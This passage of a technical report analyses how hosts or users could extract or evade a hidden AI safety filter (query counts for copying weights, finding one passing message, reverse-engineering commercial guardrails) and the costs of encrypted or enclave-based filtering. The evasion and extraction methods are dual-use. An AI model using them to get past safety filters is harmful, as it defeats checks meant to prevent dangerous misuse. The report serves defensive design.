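Here R is the rules, V₁ to Vₖ are the verdicts, I is the information the verdicts carry about the rules, and H is the entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The entropy of k yes-or-no verdicts is at most k bits.

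If a filter has 768 weights and each contains 16 unpredictable bits, exact recovery takes at least 12,288 verdicts, because each verdict reveals at most one bit. Halving takes about that many, so a cleverer method could save very little. Scores can carry far more information than verdicts. For example, 769 scores of 32 bits each can carry up to 24,608 bits.

A verdict carries a full bit only when block and allow are equally likely. If the filter blocks a share p of the queries, each verdict carries on average at most

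−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a filter that blocks one conversation in 1000, this is about 0.0114 bits, so a million ordinary verdicts carry at most about 11,400 bits. This slows down a company that tries to copy the filter from its normal traffic. Test inputs close to the threshold can carry almost 90 times as much information each.

The limit restricts how much an attacker learns, regardless of how valuable that information is. Suppose the agency's secret is which of 1000 materials matters, and the filter blocks any conversation that mentions it. Since log₂ 1000 is just under 10, the limit allows an attacker to find the material with ten verdicts. The attacker can do this by mentioning 500 of the materials in one conversation, learning from the verdict which half contains the secret, and repeating the process on that half. A cap of 1000 queries would therefore not protect this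 secret.

### How many verdicts a close copy takes

An attacker may be satisfied with a copy that is usually right. *HE-OFT* measured how many answers it takes to build one for three classifiers with 768 features each. The classifiers sort news articles by topic, encyclopedia entries by category and bank customers' questions by purpose. The attacker can submit any feature values and fits a linear model to the returned labels.

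| Classifier | Labels | Weights | Answers with scores, exact copy | Answers with labels, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 3072 | 769 | About 12,000 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 10,752 | 769 | About 50,000 |
| Bank questions | 77 | 59,136 | 769 | About 200,000 |

The number of score queries stays the same because each answer contains a score for every label. The number of label queries grows with the number of weights, at three to five queries per weight. The results roughly fit the formula

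Q ≈ 0.4 × C × d / ε,

where Q is the number of queries, C the number of labels, d the number of features and ε the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original. A safety filter has only two answers, allow and block. With C = 2, the formula gives about 6000 queries for 90% agreement, although *HE-OFT* did not test a classifier with so few labels.

According to the formula, raising agreement from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many queries. Halving needs far fewer at this level of precision, because each additional round of d queries halves the error in every weight. *HE-OFT* tested an attack that used half its queries for halving, and it did worse than random queries in 13 of 15 comparisons. The searches produced many nearly identical inputs, which add little information for fitting a model. But for the news classifier, the attack overtook random queries at about 16 queries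 per weight. At 65 per weight, it got 0.41% of decisions wrong, compared with 0.72% for random queries.

The attack still fitted a model to labelled points, whereas the three-weight example solved for the weights directly. The paper acknowledges that a cryptanalyst would solve for them directly and need fewer queries to make a precise copy. A rule owner who bases a query cap on the table's numbers may therefore set it too high.

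Agreement can also be misleading when a filter rarely blocks. If a nuclear filter blocks one conversation in 1000, a copy that never blocks anything agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The owner of such a filter should also check how often a copy catches the conversations that the original blocks. For the three classifiers, 90% agreement does mean that the copy has learned a lot, because always naming the most common label would agree with them only 49%, 25% and 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on realistic inputs and on inputs spread evenly over all possible feature values.

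### Finding one input that passes

Someone who only wants to get one message past the filter needs to know much less. For example, the conversation with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0 scores 6. An attacker who suspects that signs of coursework help can try adding 1, 2, 4 and 8 of them. The filter blocks the first three versions and allows the fourth. Two more queries, with 6 and 5 signs, show that 6 is the smallest number that works. The attacker succeeds within six queries without learning how the weights of a and b compare.

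Lowd and Meek treat getting a message past the filter as a separate problem from copying the filter. Their attacker has an ideal message, such as the spam email that would sell the most, and every change makes it less useful. The attacker wants the most useful version that the filter allows. If features can take any value and usefulness falls in proportion to the size of the change, the attacker needs to change only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to the usefulness lost per unit of change.

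Real filters often use yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain word appears, and this can make it infeasible to find all the weights. Suppose four features have weights 14, 23, 37 and 41, a fifth has weight 0.5, and the filter blocks when the sum is above 60. The fifth feature affects the verdict only if some of the others add up to exactly 60. Here, 23 and 37 add up to 60, but with hundreds of features, finding such a combination may take impractically long. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a feature ever matters is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every case would also solve a large class of hard problems.

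The attacker can still find a good message efficiently when every change counts equally, using a method from Lowd and Meek. The attacker starts with a message that the filter allows and brings it closer to the ideal one by undoing a change or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still allows the result. The final message never has more than twice as many changes as the best possible one. The attacker can succeed without learning what most of the features do.

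*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to some filters with curved boundaries. Either the blocked or the allowed inputs must form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary.

The attacker's goal therefore makes a large difference to the number of queries:

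| Goal | Three features | 768 features |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, from scores | 4 | 769 |
| All weights to ten binary digits, from verdicts | About 30 | About 7700 |
| 90% agreement, from random inputs and verdicts | Not estimated | About 6000, by *HE-OFT*'s formula |
| One message that passes, from verdicts | 6 | Possibly as few, if the attacker knows a feature that helps |

### Choosing features and writing text

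Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can choose the feature values in each query. Tramèr and colleagues call these direct queries. In an indirect query, the attacker submits raw input, such as text, and the service computes the features from it.

In the nuclear example, the company can make direct queries because it calculates the features itself. It can set one feature to 1.3125 and the rest to zero, as the halving search requires.

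A user can only type, and the three features in the small example are counts, so the user can test a = 1 and a = 2 but nothing in between. From those two verdicts, the user learns that the weight of a is more than half the threshold but no more than the threshold itself. Combining features narrows this range further, but some differences in the rules never change a verdict. For example, thresholds of 4 and 4.5 give the same verdict on every possible conversation, because all the weighted sums are whole numbers.

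The rules are harder to recover from a real service because users may not know what the features are, and changing one word can change thousands of activations at once. Users also often can't tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the language model.

These obstacles make it harder to recover the weights, but they matter less to someone looking for a single message that passes. They are also smaller if the features come from a public model, because the user can run that model to calculate the features of any text before submitting it. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers can sometimes query a service to learn how it extracts its features.

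### Filters with hidden layers

Larger filters are much harder to recover exactly. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes on a weighted sum (on) or outputs zero (off). As long as no unit switches, the whole network behaves like a linear filter. The boundary between block and allow therefore consists of flat pieces and can bend only where a unit switches.

An attacker who sees only verdicts can find a point on this boundary by binary search, then follow the boundary until it bends. The directions of the two flat pieces that meet at the bend partly reveal the weights of the unit that switched there. With enough bends from the same unit, the attacker can calculate all its weights except their overall sign, which determines the side of the bend where the unit is active. The attacker finds the signs separately, then moves on to the next layer.

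Cryptographers study this problem because a neural network resembles a cipher. Both alternate linear and nonlinear steps, and both contain secret numbers that an attacker can try to deduce by choosing inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this line of work in 2020 with an attack on networks that return scores. Attacks that use only labels came later, and an early one needed exponential time to find the signs.

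In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Shamir and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time. But for trained networks, they tested this step with access to internal values that a real attacker would not have. They later ran a complete attack using only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights they had chosen to make the signs easier to find.

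Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. Some units are almost always on, and finding an input that makes one switch off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Leaving such a unit out makes the copy noticeably wrong. They propose recovering its weights through the next layer instead.

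The same three researchers have since carried out the first complete label-only attack on deep networks trained in the usual way. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing:

| Network | Queries | Agreement, digits | Agreement, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
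| 4 hidden layers of 16 units | About 5.3 billion | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 6 hidden layers of 16 units | About 106 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% |

They recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never on. Their new method for finding signs needs no extra queries because it reuses the bends the attacker has already collected. In a separate test on a wider network, it got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per unit, while the older method got 337 right from the same bends.

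Each of the copied networks has fewer than 15,000 weights and constants, but at a million verdicts a day the attack would still take about 15 years on the smaller ones and 290 years on the larger ones. The attacker must also know the network's layout and submit any high-precision numbers as input. A host might be able to submit such inputs, but a user typing text could not. The agreement figures come from random inputs, so they don't directly show how well the copies recognise real digits or clothes.

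Better attacks may need far fewer queries. If each number in the smaller networks has 32 bits, the information limit would allow an attack with fewer than half a million queries, less than one ten-thousandth of the number Ito and colleagues used. They used nearly all their queries to collect the bends, and they name this as the step to improve. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a different step, working out which bends belong to the same unit, by several orders of magnitude, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries.

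### Filters on commercial services

Many deployed filters are language models, which are much larger than these networks. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover every parameter of a model with billions of them. An attacker can instead train another model to behave the same way. Liu and colleagues tested such attacks on general language models with budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries.

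Yao, Xia and colleagues (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, 2025) trained copies of the filtering behaviour of the commercial systems ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and reported a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees. They measured that rate with multiple-choice questions about ethical values, so it shows that the copies made similar value judgements to the originals, but it does not show that they had recovered the actual rules.

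## What encrypted filtering costs and whether the encryption will last

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides encrypted computations among several processors. BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, takes 15.0 seconds to process one encrypted text on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres, and 4.94 seconds on eight. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

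Encrypted inference has become much faster. An earlier system, THOR, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older processor, while TurboFHE takes 24.6 seconds on an A100. TurboFHE runs THOR's published program, so the gain came mainly from using the hardware better rather than from new cryptography.

| Network | H100s per conversation | Seconds | H100s for a million conversations a day |
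|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1 | 15.0 | About 170 |
| BERT-Base | 8 | 4.94 | About 460 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 | 94.5 | About 1100 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 | 25.3 | About 2300 |

The last column is the total processing time divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day. Eight processors finish a conversation sooner than one, but they spend part of that time exchanging data or waiting for each other. A company with many users would therefore need fewer processors if it ran each conversation on a single processor.

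HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, which puts it between these two networks in size, so it would probably take 15 to 95 seconds on one H100 to check a short encrypted prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each token of reasoning would need another pass through the network, and the Llama times cover only reading the prompt. Even 5 seconds is a long time to delay each chat message, but a company could use a filter this slow to review conversations afterwards.

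### What encrypting the weights adds

All these times are for encrypted text and readable weights. The nuclear example needs readable text and encrypted weights, and the difference matters for a network with several layers.

Multiplying a ciphertext by numbers the server can read takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. In systems such as *Fiona* (2026), the server can read the weights, so every layer can apply them with the first kind of multiplication.

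If the weights are encrypted and the conversation is readable, the company can use the faster kind of multiplication, between an encrypted value and a readable one, only in the first layer. That layer's outputs are encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights, which is slower. Encrypting the conversation as well therefore adds little work for a deep network. A linear filter has only one layer, so encrypting the conversation replaces the faster multiplication with the slower one.

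The expensive kind takes longer because of how ciphertexts combine. Since a CKKS ciphertext (b, a) decrypts to b + a·s with the key s, multiplying two of them gives

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two. The server has to reduce these to two again using extra key material from the key holder, a step called relinearization. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this step and similar ones often take up most of the computing time.

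Encrypted filtering also takes a lot of memory. Before a server can multiply an unencrypted weight by a ciphertext, it has to convert the weight to the same format. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 16-bit weight then takes up about 110 times as much space, because the format uses 1763-bit numbers. Many systems also repeat the weights to save computation later. In *Cerium*, the converted weights would fill 1.5 terabytes for BERT-Base and 112 terabytes for Llama-3-8B.

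*Cerium* shrinks this about a hundredfold by storing repeated values only once, but encrypted weights look random, so they contain no repeats. Each ciphertext is also a pair, which doubles the size. In the same layout, an encrypted Llama-3-8B would take 224 terabytes, the combined memory of 2,800 H100s. The company could store fewer copies and rearrange them during the computation, but each rearrangement takes time.

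*FAME* (2025) is one of the few systems designed for an encrypted model. It uses reconfigurable chips to multiply two encrypted matrices, and the model's matrix can come from a third party, such as the agency. But matrix multiplication is only part of what a network computes, so TurboFHE's times are best treated as a minimum for a deep filter with hidden weights.

### A linear filter on features the host already has

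A linear filter avoids nearly all of this. Suppose it uses 4096 activations that the company's language model has already computed. The agency encrypts the 4096 weights in a single ciphertext, and one fast multiplication gives all 4096 products. To add them up, the company shifts a copy of the list by half its length and adds it to the original, then repeats this on the result, halving the shift each time. After 12 rounds it has the total, because 2¹² = 4096.

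The cloud server in Nguyen and colleagues' system took 18 milliseconds for a similar computation. At that speed, one server could filter a million conversations in five hours. If the company sent the agency a 263-kilobyte ciphertext for each conversation and left the agency to compare the score with zero, the traffic would average about 3 megabytes a second when spread over a day.

A larger encrypted network would be more practical behind a public first-stage classifier like the one suggested earlier. If that classifier picked out one conversation in 1000, one H100 could run BERT-Base on a day's selected conversations in a little over four hours at TurboFHE's speed. Encrypting the weights would slow this down, but the company would still need far fewer than 170 processors.

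### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave, the protected part of a processor described earlier as a way to check the company's work, could also run the filter without homomorphic encryption. It works on decrypted data, so it runs at close to normal speed. Before sending it any secrets, a remote party can check a signed report of which program it is running (remote attestation).

In the nuclear example, the agency would first inspect the filtering program and record its fingerprint. It would then ask the company's processor for a signed report, check that the fingerprint matches and send the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The company would send conversations in and get readable verdicts back, without waiting for a key holder.

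In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured a system of this kind on an H100 paired with a protected AMD processor. Under loads typical of a chat service, protection slowed a 3-billion-parameter model by about 28.5% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6%. On long inputs, it added less than 1% to the delay of a 32-billion-parameter model. Small models slow down more because data must be encrypted whenever it passes between the two processors, and this takes up a larger share of their shorter running time. HaloGuard is smaller than any model they tested, so it could slow down by more than 28.5%, but this would still be very little compared with the delay from homomorphic encryption.

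Attestation took another 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. The agency could check the enclave whenever the filter restarts, so users wouldn't have to wait for this.

Their system protected only users' messages, but the same hardware can also protect the model. Anyone using it must trust the chip makers, here Nvidia and AMD. Biderman and colleagues also had to trust Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, because its virtual machines ran code they couldn't inspect. An agency that doesn't trust its host would need to avoid relying on such code.

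#### Attacks on the machine itself

The company owns the machine, so it can physically tamper with the hardware. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) exclude physical attacks from their security guarantee, along with side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing, and describe this as standard practice. Excluding these attacks is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud provider, but much less so when the host is the party most likely to want the secret.

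In October 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks on enclaves, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect encrypted data. The TEE.fail researchers built theirs for less than $1000 and extracted keys that processors use for attestation. With such a key, the company could sign a false report that the agency's program was running in an enclave. The agency would then send its weights to an ordinary program that the company could read.

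#### Probing an enclave

An enclave does not stop probing. The three-weight filter gives the same answers inside an enclave as outside, so four scores still reveal all its numbers. The company can also get those answers without the agency's help, which makes unlimited testing easier than under FHE.

The program can't reliably count its own answers, because the company could restart it from an earlier state. It could instead stop after every thousand answers and wait for a new permit from the agency.

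OpenAI is exploring this kind of hardware to protect users' data rather than to hide a filter's rules. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk at a USENIX conference, Tetali argued that encryption, enclaves and attestation could support strong safety checks without giving staff routine access to users' data. Tetali also listed practical problems that would affect a hidden filter, including appeals and software updates. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so the agency would have to inspect and approve every new version.

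### The problem behind the encryption

Homomorphic encryption depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard, rather than on chip makers. Anyone can solve the equations 4x + 2y = 22 and x + 3y = 18 to get x = 3 and y = 5. But if somebody adds a small random error to each total, making the totals 23 and 17, the same method gives x = 3.5 and y = 4.5. The attacker then has to guess which nearby whole numbers are right.

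Two unknowns are easy to guess, but learning with errors (LWE) uses hundreds or thousands, which together make up the secret key. It also gives only the remainder of each total after division by a large number called the modulus. Cryptographers call this a lattice problem because solving it amounts to finding the point nearest to a given point in a regular grid with many dimensions.

A full set of equations for n unknowns has n² coefficients, which take up a lot of space. Practical FHE therefore uses a structured version called Ring-LWE, in which each row of coefficients is the row above shifted by one place, and the number that wraps around changes sign. If the first row is (5, 2, 7, 1), the second is (−1, 5, 2, 7). The first row determines all the others, so the whole set can be stored as n numbers, where n is called the ring degree. With n = 65,536, that is 65,536 coefficients instead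 of about 4.3 billion.

The structure also gives an attacker something extra to exploit. Until recently, the best practical attacks treated structured problems like unstructured ones.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that exploits the structure. It had shown the work two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

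n^(poly(k) · log n).

Here n is the ring degree and poly(k) is a polynomial in k, the rank. The rank is the number of ring-structured components that make up the secret. Ring-LWE has one, and the more general Module-LWE can have several. If k stays the same, the running time grows much more slowly with n than an exponential does:

| Ring degree n | Exponential growth, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial growth, n^(log₂ n) |
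|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 8192 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2¹⁶⁹ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2²⁵⁶ |

These figures compare only the two kinds of growth and leave out the enormous constants in the real running time. CIRG assessed the algorithm against ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that most web browsers now support. The algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need vastly less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

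The result could still matter later. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make practical systems easier to break. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Now It Can Be Told* that constants like these often come down. According to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two encryption standards.

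### Why FHE needs its own estimate

The reassurance about ML-KEM doesn't automatically apply to FHE. CIRG notes that the new algorithm's advantage over older attacks grows with the ring degree, which is always 256 in ML-KEM. Stronger versions of ML-KEM increase the rank instead. Ryan (2026) similarly says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs an "extremely large" degree, while standardised schemes use 256, 512 or 1024.

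FHE uses much larger degrees than those standards. The encrypted language models that Gong and colleagues describe have a degree of 65,536, 64 times the largest in the standards. A CKKS ciphertext holds half as many numbers as its ring degree, so a linear filter with 4096 weights in one ciphertext needs a degree of 8192. FHE schemes also usually have a rank of one. In an update that Tsai quotes, Aaronson says the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so ML-KEM's higher rank gives it some protection that these FHE schemes lack.

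This doesn't mean that FHE is easier to break, because for a fixed rank, a larger degree still means more work for the new algorithm, as the table shows. But FHE also has a much larger modulus, which makes room for noise to grow. TurboFHE's modulus has up to 1747 bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM. Against older attacks, security depends roughly on the number of unknowns divided by the number of bits in the modulus. That ratio is about 38 for TurboFHE and 43 for the smallest ML-KEM, which has 512 unknowns. FHE's larger degree therefore mostly makes up for its larger modulus and adds little security.

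The important question for FHE is how much a large modulus helps the new algorithm. Ryan says the modulus, the error size and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CIRG's estimate of the resources an attack would need covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related digital signature standard. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public estimate for the degrees and moduli used in FHE.

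An earlier scare shows that an attack on LWE could affect FHE and ML-KEM differently. In 2024, a paper by Yilei Chen claimed a fast quantum attack on LWE. Before an error was found in the paper, *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the encryption library OpenFHE, considered what the attack would mean for FHE. CKKS and two similar schemes used combinations of degree and modulus closer to those the attack was supposed to break than did the FHE scheme TFHE or Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor.

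### Slightly faster classical attacks

CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. An attacker can rewrite a lattice problem as a logic problem and apply the faster method.

Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, works through one such attack. ChatGPT wrote the paper with Smart's prompting. For Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones, the attack takes time

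2^O(mnr / √log(mnr)),

where m is the number of ciphertexts used and r depends on the size of the errors. Without the square root, this would be ordinary exponential time in mnr. With m = 1, n = 65,536 and r = 6, the square root is only about 4, so it reduces an exponent of about 393,000 to about 91,000, ignoring constants. FHE designers usually aim to make the best known attack take about 2¹²⁸ operations, so this one is no threat at present. The paper describes itself as a derivation for mathematicians to review, not a practical attack.

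### Giving up the structure

Aaronson expects designers to fall back on unstructured lattices and wonders why they didn't accept the larger keys from the start. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

For a large network, this would mean giving up the compact ciphertexts that make encrypted inference feasible. A linear filter could work without them. In an unstructured scheme, each encrypted weight is a separate list of numbers. The company multiplies each list by the matching feature and adds up the results. If each list had 3000 numbers of 8 bytes each, 4096 weights would take up about 98 megabytes, and computing each score would take about 12 million multiplications. An ordinary processor could do that in a small fraction of a second, and the result would be only 24 kilobytes.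 The right length for the lists depends on the modulus and the noise, but even much longer lists would be practical.

Unstructured lattices aren't immune to progress either. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that an ordinary computer can break some versions, those with very small errors or a very large modulus, in time

2^Θ(n / ln ln n).

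This is slightly better than exponential, but ln ln n grows extremely slowly. For n = 3000 it is about 2.

### Ciphertexts that the host keeps

The company can copy the agency's encrypted filter on the first day and keep it for decades. If somebody later finds a practical attack on the encryption, the company can decrypt the weights in that copy, even if the agency has changed the key or stopped decrypting verdicts.

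How much it matters if the encryption is eventually broken depends on how long the filter's rules need to stay secret. If a spam filter changes every month, someone reading an old version ten years later does little harm, but knowledge about nuclear weapons can remain dangerous for generations. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists. Ryan says this concern explains why ML-KEM has spread faster than new signature schemes.

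An enclave has a similar weakness. The company could record the encrypted message that delivered the weights to the enclave and decrypt it later if the key exchange protecting it turned out to be breakable.

The agency could choose a larger ring degree as a safety margin, but this would add less protection than it used to. Doubling the degree from 8,192 to 16,384 without changing the modulus roughly doubles the exponent in the amount of computation older attacks need. In the simplified formula for the new algorithm, the exponent rises only from 169 to 196.

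CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. For a linear filter, the agency could split its weights into two rows of random-looking numbers, as in the earlier example with two servers, then encrypt one row with a structured lattice scheme and the other with a different kind of scheme. The company would compute a result from each row, and the agency would decrypt both results and add them. Someone who broke only one scheme would find a row of random numbers. This doesn't work for a deep network run entirely by the company, because each nonlinear step needs the two results added together.

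If the company holds only one of the rows and a separate organisation runs the other, the weights don't need encryption. No future algorithm could recover them from the company's row alone, so they stay secret as long as the other organisation keeps its row from the company.
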